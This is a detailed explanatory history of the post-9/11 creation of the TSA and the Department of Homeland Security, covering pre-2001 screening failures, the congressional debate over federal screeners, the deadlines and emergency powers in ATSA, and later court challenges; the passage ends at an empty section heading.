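# How the United States created the TSA and the Department of Homeland Security after September 2001

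## Airport screening and domestic security before September 2001

On 19 November 2001, 69 days after hijackers crashed four airliners and killed thousands of people, President George W. Bush signed the Aviation and Transportation Security Act (ATSA). The act moved the screening of airline passengers and their bags from the airlines to a new federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which was at first part of the Department of Transportation. The TSA had one year to put federal screeners into 429 commercial airports. It had to hire 33,000 for passenger checkpoints, according to *Aviation Security* (Dillingham 2002), testimony for Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO). On 25 November 2002, Bush signed the Homeland Security Act, which merged 22 existing agencies, including the TSA, into a cabinet department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

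### Who ran the checkpoints

The old system dated from 1973, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator inside the Department of Transportation, responded to a run of hijackings by ordering airlines to screen every passenger. The airlines could use their own employees, but most hired security companies. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2000) reported that almost 100 companies employed an estimated 18,000 screeners, who checked more than 2 million people a day. At a large airport, several companies usually worked under contracts with different airlines, and the airport authority had no jurisdiction over any of them.

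The FAA set the minimum standards for screeners. They had to read, write and speak English, have a high school education or an equivalent mix of schooling and experience, and complete 12 hours of classroom training and 40 hours on the job. FAA agents also posed as passengers and tried to carry test objects through checkpoints. When a screener missed a standard test object, such as a gun, the FAA could fine the airline up to $11,000, but it had no comparable authority over the company that hired, trained and paid the screener.

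Airlines bore most of the cost of screening and had good reason to keep it down. The Department of Transportation's inspector general described "great pressures from the air carriers to control security costs" to the 9/11 Commission (2004). The FAA was poorly placed to resist this pressure because Congress had charged it with promoting the aviation industry as well as regulating it. The legal standard required airlines only to screen in order to "prevent or deter" the carrying of weapons, and they had fought off an FAA attempt to change this to "prevent and detect." According to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Report* (2004), airline security officials tended to describe their duty as deterrence and to treat the absence of hijackings as proof of success.

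### The test record

In 1978 screeners missed 13 percent of the objects that FAA agents hid in carry-on bags, a rate that both the agency and the airlines called "significant and alarming." In 1987 they missed about 20 percent. No later figure is public, because in 1997 the FAA began to treat its test results as sensitive security information. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2001), testimony given nine days after the attacks, reports without giving figures that detection continued to decline between 1991 and 1999, and that screeners did worse as the tests came closer to what a terrorist might try. GAO's auditors had seen the secret results, which are better evidence of a trend than two public figures nine years apart, and the FAA agreed that performance was unsatisfactory.

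The FAA reported that it had almost met its goal for finding dangerous objects in carry-on bags. Its agents ran two kinds of test, one with standard objects and a harder one with mock bombs, and the agency pooled the results into a single rate. In fiscal year 1999 screeners did worse on both kinds than the year before, yet the pooled rate rose because agents had used a larger share of standard objects. For example, if screeners found 80 percent of standard objects and 40 percent of mock bombs, and agents used equal numbers of each, the pooled rate would be 60 percent. If both rates then fell by two percentage points but three-quarters of the tests used standard objects, the pooled rate would rise to 68 percent. GAO asked for separate goals, but the FAA declined, saying that its parent department wanted to limit the number of goals.

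Since 1979, auditors had blamed low pay, limited training and constant turnover. GAO put annual screener turnover at 126 percent at 19 large airports from May 1998 through April 1999, based on what the airports told the FAA. At that rate, more people left in a year than the companies employed at any one time. Rates ranged from 37 percent in Honolulu and 53 percent at New York's Kennedy airport to 375 percent in Atlanta and 416 percent in St. Louis. (A plain average of the 19 rates is 148 percent, so GAO's figure presumably gives more weight to airports with more screeners.) At one airport GAO visited, companies had trained 993 screeners over about a year, and 142 of them still worked there at the end.

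Low pay explains much of this. At 14 of the 19 airports, some companies started screeners at $6.00 an hour or less, and at five of those the starting wage was the federal minimum, $5.15. At one airport, a screener could start at $6.25 while a fast-food restaurant in the same building offered $7. The work was also monotonous, because screeners spent hours searching X-ray images for something that almost never appeared.

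Turnover is less clearly the cause of the misses than the audits suggest. The Commission's staff compared test results at the checkpoints the hijackers used with national averages. At Boston's Logan airport, where annual turnover had been 207 percent, screeners met or beat the average overall, though they fell short with metal detectors. At Washington Dulles, where turnover was 90 percent, they fell below it with both metal detectors and X-ray machines. If turnover alone explained the misses, Logan's screeners should have done worse than those at Dulles. However, the comparison covers only two airports, and the turnover figures are older than the test results.

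GAO also studied screening in Belgium, Canada, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Screener turnover there was about 50 percent a year or less. Most of these countries required longer training and paid screeners more; Belgian screeners earned the equivalent of about $14 an hour. In a joint test in 1998, screeners from one unnamed country found more than twice as many objects as American screeners did. Private companies commonly staffed the checkpoints in these countries too, but they answered to the government or the airport rather than to airlines. GAO could not tell which of these differences mattered, and in June 2000 it did not recommend changing the American arrangement. By 20 September 2001, it was telling the Senate that responsibility for screening "may no longer appropriately rest with air carriers."

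### The certification rule that never came

In the Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996, Congress tried to close the gap in the FAA's authority by directing the agency to certify screening companies. A presidential commission led by Vice President Al Gore endorsed the idea the next year. Companies would have had to meet performance, training and equipment standards to earn and keep a certificate. FAA officials expected that the risk of losing it would lead companies to raise wages and keep their better employees.

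Before it could certify anyone, the FAA had to set a passing score, which required a reliable measure of how well screeners detected dangerous objects. It planned to use threat image projection, a system that occasionally puts a false picture of a gun or bomb on the X-ray screen and records whether the screener reacts. The FAA had planned to start installing 284 units in April 1998, but because of hardware and software problems it decided instead to buy new X-ray machines with the system built in. By March 2000 it had 30 of these machines at six airports, and it did not expect to cover every airport until the end of fiscal year 2003.

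The rule was slow to develop. Before adopting a binding regulation, a US agency must normally publish a draft and consider public comments, a procedure known as notice and comment. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, also reviews major rules. Morgan's briefing for Congress, *Aviation Security Technologies and Procedures* (2001), reports that the FAA published its draft on 5 January 2000, after the March 1999 date it had set for the finished rule. Late in 2000 Congress passed another law requiring a final version by 31 May 2001, but the FAA missed that deadline too. The rule was nearly ready on 11 September, when the attacks led officials to put it on hold, and Dillingham confirmed the following summer that the FAA had never issued it.

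In explaining the delay, GAO stressed the late machines, while FAA officials told the 9/11 Commission's staff that the budget office had held up the proposal over its cost. Both explanations are probably right, but for different years. The FAA spent almost five years on a reform that Congress had ordered, and nobody outside the agency could force it to finish.

### What the hijackers carried

The evidence only partly supports the conclusion that the hijackers got through because screeners were bad at their jobs. The table draws on two 9/11 Commission staff statements from January 2004, *The Four Flights* and *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks*.

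| Item | Evidence that hijackers had it | Rule on 11 September 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Knives with blades under 4 inches | Callers reported knives on all four flights; purchase records point to short blades | Allowed |
| Box cutters | One report, from Flight 77 | Barred from the cabin, allowed in checked bags |
| Mace or pepper spray | Callers on Flights 11 and 175 | Barred without the airline's permission |
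| Bomb, real or fake | Reported threats on Flights 11, 175 and 93 | Explosives barred |
| Gun | A garbled FAA note about Flight 11, which no witness supports | Barred |

The hijackers' main weapon, a short knife, was one that passengers could lawfully carry. The airlines' checkpoint guide, which the FAA had approved, expressly permitted pocket knives with blades under four inches, and a screener who found one would most likely have handed it back. It took about as much metal as a small handgun contains to set off a walk-through detector. FAA agents never used short knives as test objects, so screeners' dismal test results do not show how well they would have found them. Screeners had to use common sense to distinguish a permitted "pocket utility knife" from a forbidden box cutter, and the guide did not explain how.

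Screeners should have stopped the hijackers' pepper spray, and in early 2004 the 9/11 Commission's staff still could not say how it got aboard. At Dulles, where cameras recorded the checkpoint, two of the five hijackers set off both metal detectors. A screener passed a hand-held detector over each of them and let them go without finding out what had caused the alarms. An expert who watched the tape for the Commission rated the screening "marginal at best." Logan and Newark had no cameras at their checkpoints. The Commission found no sign that the plotters had chosen particular airports, and its staff believed the plotters had prepared a plan that would work against a competent screener.

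Ten of the 19 hijackers were marked for extra attention, most by a computer program and two by an airline agent at the counter, but this affected only their checked bags. Until the FAA computerized the system in the late 1990s, passengers marked this way also had their carry-on bags searched. The agency dropped that search mainly out of concern about discrimination and delay, and because it thought the most likely attacker was a bomber who would not board the plane himself. Restoring the search would have offered a better chance of finding the spray than any general raise in screeners' pay. The flight crews had been trained to cooperate, on the assumption that hijackers want to bargain.

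A more skilled workforce applying the same rules would therefore probably have let the knives through. However, the FAA allowed short blades partly because checkpoints could not find them without far more sensitive detectors, which would have caused many more false alarms and longer lines. It had rejected a ban in 1993 for that reason. Changing the rule did not require a new agency; the Secretary of Transportation ended the allowance for small knives on 12 September 2001.

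### How Washington makes an agency, and where security sat

An official can ban pocket knives by issuing an order under existing powers. A president can also create an office by executive order, a written directive to the executive branch. Bush did this on 8 October 2001 with the Office of Homeland Security, a White House staff that could advise and coordinate. Such an office cannot command private companies unless an existing law authorizes it, and it can spend only what Congress has provided. Creating new powers over an industry or adding tens of thousands of federal employees requires a statute.

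To become law, a bill must pass the House and the Senate in identical form. When their versions differ, members of both chambers can meet in a conference committee to negotiate a single version, on which each chamber then votes again. The Congressional Research Service's *Selected Aviation Security Legislation in the Aftermath of the September 11 Attack* follows the rival aviation bills of autumn 2001 through such a conference. A law may authorize spending on a program, but the money comes only when Congress passes an appropriation. An agency can therefore have duties and deadlines without the money to meet them. In July 2002, for example, the TSA had $2.4 billion for the year and was asking for $4.4 billion more.

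The new body also needs a place in the executive branch. A department is led by a secretary who sits in the president's cabinet. Most agencies, including the FAA, belong to a department and compete within it for money and attention. A few, such as the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), belong to no department.

In 2001 several federal departments shared responsibility for domestic security. The Justice Department included the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which led on terrorism cases, and the Immigration and Naturalization Service. The Treasury Department included the Customs Service and the Secret Service, and the Transportation Department included the Coast Guard and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The State Department issued visas, and the Defense Department was training local emergency crews for chemical, biological and nuclear attacks. A committee run from the White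 House tried to coordinate counterterrorism across these departments. Some proposals to merge some of the agencies predated the attacks.

The separation between departments left the FAA with a shorter watchlist than the State Department's. The State Department's list, called TIPOFF, had some 60,000 names of known and suspected terrorists, while the FAA's list of people airlines were barred from carrying had 12. The FAA's former security chief told the 9/11 Commission that he first heard of TIPOFF at its hearings in January 2004. Much of the information was also classified, and the FAA's intelligence chief said the intelligence agencies would have had to clear each name separately before airlines could see it. The State Department added Nawaf al Hazmi and Khalid al Mihdhar to TIPOFF in late August 2001, but nobody passed their names to the FAA, and both men boarded Flight 77 on 11 September.

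## Choosing who would run and staff airport screening

### What officials did under existing law

The ban on small knives was one of several measures officials took without a new law. On the morning of 11 September 2001, the FAA ordered every civilian aircraft over the United States to land, and passenger flights did not resume for two days. The agency then issued security directives, which airlines and airports must obey. Among other things, these banned parking within 300 feet of terminals and required more use of bomb-detection machines. National Guard soldiers stood at the checkpoints of every major airport. FBI and Border Patrol agents served as temporary air marshals, the armed federal officers who travel on some passenger flights. Senator Kay Bailey Hutchison, a Texas Republican, listed these deployments in the Senate's last debate on ATSA. The Congressional Record page containing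 the debate is titled *Afghan Women and Children Relief Act of 2001* (2001), after an unrelated item that precedes it.

The soldiers did not replace the screeners, who still worked for the same companies under the same airline contracts. Senators described many lapses. In Chicago, screeners found two knives on a passenger and sent him on to the gate, where another search found seven more knives, a stun gun and a can of mace. At Logan, a screener fell asleep at his post, and passengers had to leave their planes and go through security again. Over the Veterans Day weekend in November, a spot check found fewer than 30 percent of bomb-detection machines in continuous use, despite the FAA's order. Senators Joseph Lieberman and Ernest Hollings both cited the Department of Transportation's inspector general on the share of checked bags screened for explosives, but Lieberman put it at less than 10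 percent and Hollings at less than 5.

The list of lapses shows that Congress was still reading about weapons on planes while it argued over the bill, but not whether screening had improved since August. Abrams (2001), in *House OKs aviation security bill*, reported that Bush could strengthen cockpit doors and expand the air marshal program by executive order if Congress failed to agree. Moving screening to federal employees required a statute.

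### Federal employees or supervised contractors

GAO listed four ways to assign screening in testimony that autumn (available from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee). Congress could leave screening with the airlines under new requirements, give it to the airports, or create a federal agency or a federal corporation to run it. The inspector general favored federal control. His testimony of 21 September, *Aviation Security in the United States* (Office of Inspector General, 2001), suggested one central federal organization or a non-profit federal corporation.

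Neither the airport option nor the corporation reached a floor vote. The House and Senate bills both made screening a federal responsibility but differed over who should employ the screeners and which department should be in charge.

The Bush administration wanted to keep private screeners but train them better and supervise them more closely. Government Executive's *Bush draft airport security proposal* (2001) reproduces a draft bill that would have let the Secretary of Transportation contract with almost anyone, including state governments and private firms, on any terms he thought appropriate and without following the usual procurement laws.

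The FAA estimated that an all-federal workforce would need 28,000 people and cost about $1.8 billion a year, according to the Congressional Research Service. That comes to about $64,000 per position, which presumably includes benefits and overhead, while a screener working full time at $6.00 an hour earned about $12,500. Representative John Mica, the Florida Republican who chaired the House aviation subcommittee, cited a higher Congressional Budget Office estimate of 31,000 people. Supporters of contractors expected their option to cost less, but the House bill would also have allowed the government to set minimum pay and would have required more training, so some of the extra cost would have come with either choice.

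Supporters of federal screeners argued that searching people for weapons is police work. In the debate of 1 November, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Secure Transportation for America Act of 2001* (2001), House Democratic leader Richard Gephardt asked, "Do you want to contract out the U.S. Marines?" Supporters also thought that travelers would have more confidence in federal officers, and that the FBI and CIA would be reluctant to share intelligence with contract workers who might leave within weeks. In a later report, the Congressional Research Service called turnover a key factor in the decision to create a federal workforce.

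Republicans answered that the federal government can control how a job is done without employing the people who do it. Pilots and aircraft mechanics hold federal licenses but work for private companies, and contract guards protected federal courthouses and nuclear facilities. Those guards are more like screeners than the Marines are, since they too control who enters a protected place. Republicans also pointed to government failures. The FAA had never finished its certification rule, and a federal employee had issued a visa to Mohamed Atta, one of the hijackers.

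The companies' record was the strongest evidence against contractors. The government had fined Argenbright Security more than $1.5 million in a case that involved hiring people with criminal records and filing false documents. The company was then accused of violating its probation. Peter DeFazio, an Oregon Democrat, asked how FAA officials could control a company that had ignored its probation. Don Young, the Alaska Republican who chaired the House Transportation Committee, replied that airlines had driven down the price of security, and that under his bill the government would set pay, check backgrounds and have the power to dismiss the whole company. Argenbright was working for airlines when it broke the rules, so its conduct is weak evidence of how a contractor would behave with the government as its customer.

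Both sides also used foreign examples. John Duncan, a Tennessee Republican, said that hijackings in Europe had fallen sharply in the 1990s after most screening there went to private companies. Hollings, the South Carolina Democrat who sponsored the Senate bill, replied that there had still been 20 hijackings in Europe in eight years, while the Israeli airline El Al had gone 30 years without one. James Oberstar of Minnesota, the senior Democrat on Young's committee, added that British newspapers had reported serious lapses at Heathrow and that the British government was investigating Securicor, Argenbright's parent company. Duncan also cited a former El Al security chief who had told a newspaper that making screeners federal employees would be a big mistake.

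This evidence does not isolate the effect of who employs the screener. El Al also kept its cockpit doors locked throughout the flight, checked passengers a second time at boarding and controlled access to the tarmac. GAO had found that European screening also differed from American screening in training, pay and accountability. The European record does show that privately employed screeners could do better than American screeners had done. This supports the case for the House bill, which would have copied much of the European arrangement, but it does not show that federal employees would have done worse.

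Two practical objections to a federal workforce remained. House Republicans said it could take years to put in place. Greg Ganske, an Iowa Republican who backed the Senate bill, replied that the House plan could be quicker only if the government rehired the screeners already at the checkpoints. The other objection was that civil service rules make it hard to fire poor workers, but Congress could waive those rules for screeners. Oberstar had proposed a force outside the civil service, and the final act let the TSA dismiss screeners at will and barred them from striking.

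### Justice or Transportation

The Senate bill placed screening under the Attorney General, who heads the Justice Department. Conrad Burns, a Montana Republican, had proposed this in an amendment that the Senate accepted by voice vote without debate. Burns explained his reasons only in November, after he had lost. He said the Justice Department already had the intelligence and knew how to guard secure areas, so it could start sooner than a new bureaucracy. He also objected to leaving security with the department that promoted air travel, comparing it to letting football teams referee their own games.

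Hollings had seen what worried Burns. He recalled Transportation Secretary Norman Mineta warning in a meeting that strict security in Anchorage would drive flights to Vancouver.

The House bill kept security in the Transportation Department but moved it from the FAA to a new TSA, which would be responsible for every mode of transport, including railways and pipelines. Supporters argued that this gave one official clear responsibility. The head of the TSA could not have a financial interest in a transportation or security company. The Senate bill put screeners under the Justice Department but left air marshals in Transportation, under guidelines from the Attorney General. Oberstar denied that this division was confusing and listed four duties that would belong to Justice.

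Mica told the House that the Justice Department, which would run screening under the Senate plan, had written that the work would interfere with its main responsibility, fighting terrorism. A reluctant department would have been poorly suited to managing a new workforce of 28,000, and Justice had no experience of moving hundreds of millions of passengers a year through airports. The House plan met only part of Burns's objection, however, because it separated security from the FAA but left both under a secretary who was also responsible for the health of the airlines.

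### The votes and the bargain

Hollings introduced S. 1447 on 21 September. The Senate passed it 100–0 on 11 October, but the White House had "serious concerns" about federal screeners, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aviation Security Bill Clears U.S. Senate*, and Tom DeLay, the House Republican whip, had vowed to fight them. The article also reported that the White House was willing to compromise and that many rank-and-file House Republicans seemed to favor a federal takeover.

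Young introduced his rival bill, H.R. 3150, on 17 October. It required uniformed federal supervisors but let the new agency decide whether the screeners themselves would be federal or private employees. Its supporters renamed it the Airport Security Federalization Act, although it would have allowed every screener to remain a private employee. Mica said that he and the committee's Democrats had come "within one word" of a joint bill. Oberstar blamed Republican leaders for preventing an agreement.

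On 1 November the House voted first on the Senate text, which Oberstar offered as a substitute for Young's Republican bill. If passed, it would have gone straight to Bush, and its supporters said he had promised to sign it. Bush nevertheless spent the day lobbying for Young's bill, meeting members in the morning and telephoning undecided ones. Republican leaders also added provisions that Democrats described as bids for votes, including money for airline caterers and limits on lawsuits over the attacks. The Senate text failed by 214 votes to 218, and would have passed if three members had switched from no to yes. Abrams reported that eight Republicans voted for it and six Democrats against it. The House then approved Young's bill by 286 to 139, which sent the two versions to a conference committee.

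The House named its negotiators on 6 November and the Senate named its own a day later. They announced a deal on 15 November. Hollings and Trent Lott, the Senate Republican leader, helped broker it with House Republicans, according to Government Executive's *Congress passes bill federalizing airport security*.

| Question | Senate bill | House bill | Final act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs screeners | Federal government | Federal government or contractors, as the agency decides | Federal government within a year, except at up to five airports |
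| Who is in charge | Justice Department | New TSA in the Transportation Department | New TSA in the Transportation Department, outside the FAA |
| Can airports return to contractors | No general opt-out | Contractors allowed from the start | Airports may apply after two years of federal screening |

The Senate won on employment and the House on the choice of department. The five exceptions formed a pilot program of volunteer airports, one from each of five security categories. In the House's final debate, Vernon Ehlers, a Michigan Republican, welcomed the pilot as a way to find out whether federal or contract screeners did better, "if either one does" (Congressional Record, 2001). It was a weak test of that, because airports that volunteer may differ from those that do not, and one airport of each kind is very few. The pilot did give supporters of contractors a partial concession, and the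 opt-out gave them another chance to keep contract screening. Under both provisions, contractors would work for the federal government, so neither restored the old arrangement with the airlines.

Both sides said they had won. Young claimed that the act was 98 percent the House's work, while John McCain, the Arizona Republican who co-sponsored the Senate bill, said the Senate got about 95 percent of what it wanted. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the two bills had so much in common. The Senate approved the deal on 16 November, and the House followed the same day by 410 to 9. Bush signed it on 19 November.

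### Why it took only 69 days

The FAA had spent almost five years on a rule for certifying screening companies. Congress replaced the entire system in less than ten weeks, partly because of the audits described earlier. The Congressional Research Service says that years of poor reports and slow regulation, together with the scale of the attacks, produced a consensus for a deeper federal role. Legislators could also draw on existing proposals. Young's bill took its interim employment standards largely from the FAA's unfinished rule, and Senator Byron Dorgan had already attached his provision on passenger lists to two other bills. The audits helped Congress act quickly, but it was the attacks that made members want to act, because auditors had been reporting bad results since 1979 without prompting any comparable change.

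The two chambers also agreed on most issues, which helped. Both bills provided for more air marshals, stronger cockpit doors, background checks and a passenger fee. The Congressional Research Service counted only two major conflicts in conference, over who would employ the screeners and which department would be in charge. Having two conflicts rather than one probably made a settlement easier, since each chamber could give way on something. Still, the argument over employment was the main cause of delay. The Senate passed its bill 20 days after Hollings introduced it, but both chambers took another 36 days to approve the same text.

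Members of both parties feared for the airlines, which gave them a reason to compromise. William Lipinski, an Illinois Democrat, told the House that airlines were operating over 2,000 fewer flights a day than a year earlier and that passenger numbers had fallen by 25 percent. He blamed the lack of a security law, although the weakening economy and continuing special restrictions at Reagan National Airport, outside Washington, could also have contributed. Many members shared his view, and Hollings called the act an "airline stimulus bill."

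Economic fear alone cannot explain the timing, though. The House passed a $15 billion rescue package for the airlines on 21 September, ten days after the attacks. Oberstar complained about the contrast with aviation security legislation in a press release from the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee Democrats, *Oberstar Calls on House and Senate to Work Quickly on Aviation Security* (2001). The same worry about air travel lay behind both measures, but the security bill, which divided the parties over federal employment, took more than five times as long to get through Congress.

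The approach of Thanksgiving, on 22 November, best explains the last two weeks. It is the busiest travel period of the year, and members wanted to go home with a law. Burns said that he and other doubters "were told we had to pass something before Thanksgiving." He pointed out that passengers would be no safer that week, and McCain agreed that the new system would take at least a year to put in place. The deadline had more to do with reassuring the public than with changing the checkpoints. An airliner crash in Queens, New York, on 12 November may have added to the pressure. Investigators were treating it as an accident, but Senator Barbara Boxer said that everyone in Congress must have felt that the next one could be a bomb.

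Staff rushed to finish the bill, working through the night before the final votes. At about 5 a.m. a computer failure destroyed part of the agreed text, and they had to reconstruct it from earlier work. Ted Stevens of Alaska, who had not signed the conference report, told the Senate that he had first read it that morning and could not tell whether small planes flying between Alaskan villages would need screening. The negotiators had meant to require airlines to honor the tickets of carriers that suspended service because of war, terrorism, insolvency or bankruptcy, but the staff left out war and terrorism when they reconstructed that section. McCain and Hollings promised to correct the mistake in a later bill.

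## Setting the new agency's powers, deadlines and funding

In ATSA, Congress gave the TSA a list of tasks with deadlines and exempted it from many procedures that slow federal agencies down. Most of these exemptions came with a safeguard, but several safeguards were weak.

### Taking over from the FAA and the airlines

Section 101 of the *Aviation and Transportation Security Act* (2001) gave the head of the TSA three months to assume the FAA's aviation security duties. The Secretary of Transportation would set the schedule after consulting the airlines and the FAA. Until the TSA had a confirmed head, the act let the Secretary or his designee do the job. The TSA took over on 17 February 2002, two days before the deadline.

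The TSA could not replace thousands of contract screeners by then, so the act let it assume the airlines' contracts with the screening companies, subject to compensation for the parties. An airline could also transfer a contract by agreement. The TSA had to sign any such agreement within 90 days of the act. The agreement would last 180 days, with one possible 90-day extension. Even an agreement signed on the last day and extended in full would end about 360 days after the act, just before federal screeners were due at every airport. Airlines could also transfer their screening equipment to the TSA at no cost to the government.

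This avoided a gap in screening, but the companies that Congress had just voted to replace stayed at the checkpoints for most of another year. In July 2002, GAO told the Senate that contract screeners still worked at most airports and had not received the upgraded training. Since the takeover, there had been evacuations at 124 airports and 631 flights had been recalled because passengers who had already passed a checkpoint were found with guns, knives or other potential weapons. GAO gave no earlier figures for comparison, and airports may have become quicker to evacuate after the attacks.

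### The deadlines

The final text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on S. 1447, Aviation and Transportation Security Act* (2001), gives the main dates in its screening and employment sections.

| Deadline | What the TSA had to do | Leeway in the text |
|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2001 (30 days) | Set hiring standards for federal screeners | Could add to the minimum standards but not drop any |
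| 18 January 2002 (60 days) | Have a system for screening every checked bag | Several methods allowed, including matching bags to passengers |
| 18 January 2002 (60 days) | Write a training plan with 40 classroom hours and 60 on the job | An equivalent program could replace the classroom hours |
| 19 November 2002 (one year) | Deploy enough federal screeners at every airport and certify this to Congress | Up to five pilot airports could use contractors |
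| 31 December 2002 | Have enough explosives detection machines to screen every checked bag | Another method allowed where machines were unavailable |

GAO had complained that many earlier security plans had no deadlines, which made it hard to hold anyone to them. ATSA set dates that Congress could check. After six months, the TSA also had to report when it had installed each baggage screening system and when each began working. However, the section with the main dates set no penalty for missing them, so the pressure on the TSA to meet them was political.

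The 60-day baggage deadline was achievable because the act accepted weak methods such as bag matching, which only confirms that the passenger who checked a bag has boarded the plane. Bag matching can stop a bomber who stays behind, but not one who is willing to die, as the hijackers had been. Congress treated it as a stopgap until explosive-detection machines arrived.

The December deadline committed the TSA to screening every bag by machine before anyone had shown that enough machines could be built and installed in time. Some security experts proposed sorting passengers by risk and reserving the slowest and most expensive checks for the bags of those who might be a threat. They argued that this would require fewer machines and make it easier to switch to better ones later. The TSA and others replied that the quicker equipment that would be used for most bags might miss explosives. The existing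 machines also gave frequent false alarms. The requirement to screen every bag by machine had already largely ruled out the experts' proposal.

Congress was much less strict about how well screeners had to perform. The law required the TSA to deploy the screeners and machines ("shall") but only allowed it to set acceptable levels of screening performance within 180 days ("may"). It also required annual performance plans and reports, and allowed the head of the agency a bonus of up to 30 percent of salary based on the Secretary's evaluation. GAO's *Transportation Security Administration* (2003) praised the agency's "impressive start" on management practices of this kind, but that praise does not show that screeners were finding more weapons.

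### Rules without notice and comment

Any federal agency can skip notice and comment for "good cause," but it may have to convince a court that the usual procedure would have been impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. ATSA gave the TSA a broader exemption. If the agency's head "determines" that a regulation or security directive must be issued immediately to protect transportation security, he "shall" issue it without notice, comment or the Secretary's prior approval.

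The clause overrides any other law or executive order, including orders that require a cost-benefit analysis. It also removes review by the White House budget office, which it does not name, because that office reviews major rules under an executive order. FAA officials had blamed the office for holding up the certification rule. The FAA could already issue security directives to airlines and airports, as it did after the attacks. The clause also covers full regulations and every other mode of transport.

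The main safeguard was the Transportation Security Oversight Board, which had to ratify or disapprove each emergency rule within 30 days. It had seven members: the Secretaries of Transportation, Defense and the Treasury, the Attorney General, the director of the CIA, and representatives of the National Security Council and the Office of Homeland Security. The first five could send designees. The chairman was the Secretary of Transportation, whose prior approval the TSA no longer needed. Airlines, airports and passengers had no seat, and the board had to close its meetings whenever it discussed sensitive security information.

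Under the 2001 text, an emergency rule stayed in force unless the board disapproved it or the TSA rescinded it. Congress later changed this, and under the current U.S. Code section *Transportation Security Administration*, an emergency rule lapses after 90 days unless the board ratifies it.

The TSA also faced limits outside emergencies. Before issuing an ordinary regulation, it had to consider whether the cost was excessive for the security added, although it did not have to estimate the number and monetary value of lives saved if doing so was not feasible. The FAA could block an aviation security measure that might make an aircraft unsafe to fly, unless the Secretary of Transportation overruled it. The operator of a smaller airport could certify that it had adequate safeguards, and the parking restrictions imposed there after the attacks would then end unless the TSA objected within a set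 period, which was 15 days for the smallest airports.

### The emergency power in practice

A dispute over railways two decades later produced the fullest public account of the power in use. In October 2022 the TSA ordered certain railways to protect their computer systems against attack, and it has reissued the order as an emergency measure every year since. The railway company CN challenged the 2024 and 2025 versions. In August 2025 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, ruled for the TSA in *Grand Trunk Corporation v. Transportation Security Administration*.

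CN argued that an emergency is a definite, unforeseen event that demands an immediate response, like a fire or flood, so a threat that continues for years cannot be one. It also objected that the TSA had done no cost-benefit analysis. The TSA estimated that a permanent version of the program would cost freight railways about $100 million a year, much of which they were already paying under the directives. The American Short Line and Regional Railroad Association and the Association of American Railroads (2024) and nine states led by the South Carolina Attorney General (2024) filed briefs supporting CN.

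The judges conceded that CN's idea of an emergency had "intuitive appeal" but said that the test under the statute is whether the TSA determines that it must act immediately. They noted that presidents have kept other national emergencies in force for decades, and that the TSA had updated its orders as intelligence changed. They also said that the TSA's duty to weigh costs did not apply to directives, because ATSA requires it to weigh the cost of a "regulation," while the emergency clause covers a "regulation or security directive."

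The court also gave weight to the oversight board's repeated ratification of the orders, writing that seven senior officials "from other agencies" had agreed. This overstates the board's independence. One of the seven seats belongs to DHS, the TSA's own department since 2003, and the Secretary of Homeland Security now chairs the board, according to the U.S. Code. Ratification shows agreement within the executive branch, which has some value when several departments have their own intelligence and interests, but it is a poor substitute for hearing from the companies that must carry out the orders.

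CN's best evidence was the TSA's timetable. In each revised order, the agency said it intended to replace the directive with a permanent rule. Because it could renew the emergency order every year, it had less reason to finish the slower rulemaking process. It did not publish a draft rule until November 2024, two years after the first order. When the court ruled, the comment period had been over for six months and the TSA had still not issued a final rule.

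GAO had found a similar problem in aviation. After reviewing TSA directives and interviewing ten airlines, it recommended that the TSA define a process, with time frames, for either canceling a directive or moving its requirements into airlines' regular security programs. It also recommended that the TSA define more clearly how it consulted airlines and record what they said. DHS agreed to all three recommendations.

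Courts have enforced one limit on the TSA's power to issue rules without public comment. In 2023 the agency required the largest airports to randomly search their own workers, after inviting only airport operators to comment. It heard from 170 operators as well as trade groups, and nearly all raised concerns. Many thought the TSA should do the searching itself. The agency had taken almost three years to finish the rule and did not invoke its emergency power. In *City of Billings v. Transportation Security Administration*, Srinivasan (2025) held for the federal appeals court in Washington that the TSA should have let the public comment, including the workers who would be searched. The court left the rule in place while the TSA either redid it properly or decided it was unnecessary.

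The same court sided with the TSA when the agency did use its emergency procedures. In January 2026 it rejected a challenge by the operator of Spokane's airport to cybersecurity requirements issued in 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *TSA Defeats Spokane Airport Board's Cybersecurity Rule Challenge* (2026). These rulings leave the TSA with wide freedom once it declares a matter urgent.

### Hiring, firing and buying

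ATSA applied the FAA's personnel system to the TSA and let the TSA modify it. The FAA had operated outside most civil service law since 1996, so the TSA could use an existing system instead of waiting for a new one. The act gave the head of the TSA even broader power over screeners, including the power to hire, discipline and dismiss them and set their pay and conditions "notwithstanding any other provision of law." This clause let the TSA dismiss screeners without the usual civil service protections, though the act does not use the words "at will."

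Screeners lost the most, because their job security and working conditions now depended on the head of the agency. Their union rights remained in dispute for decades, and a judge ruled on them as recently as January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Must Continue to Recognize TSA Union* (2026).

The act also banned strikes by anyone who screens passengers or bags, whether they work for the government or a private company. Federal employees already had no right to strike, so the ban mattered most at airports that used contractors.

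Congress limited whom the TSA could hire. Screeners had to be US citizens, pass a selection test and undergo a background check. They also needed 100 hours of training, almost double the FAA's old minimum of 52. A screener who failed a covert or other operational test could not resume the task tested without further training, and one who failed an annual review could not stay in the job. These rules protected standards but made it harder to hire quickly, partly because the citizenship requirement excluded some experienced people regardless of their test scores.

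For equipment and supplies, the TSA inherited the FAA's purchasing system, which was also exempt from most ordinary procurement law. This made it faster to buy thousands of baggage-screening machines, but it removed some of the usual checks just as a new agency with few experienced staff began spending billions of dollars. The Department of Transportation's inspector general could still audit and investigate the agency. GAO warned in July 2002 that the TSA needed strong controls over costs and contractors because it was buying so much. Congress later repealed the purchasing exemption but kept the separate personnel system.

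### Who would pay

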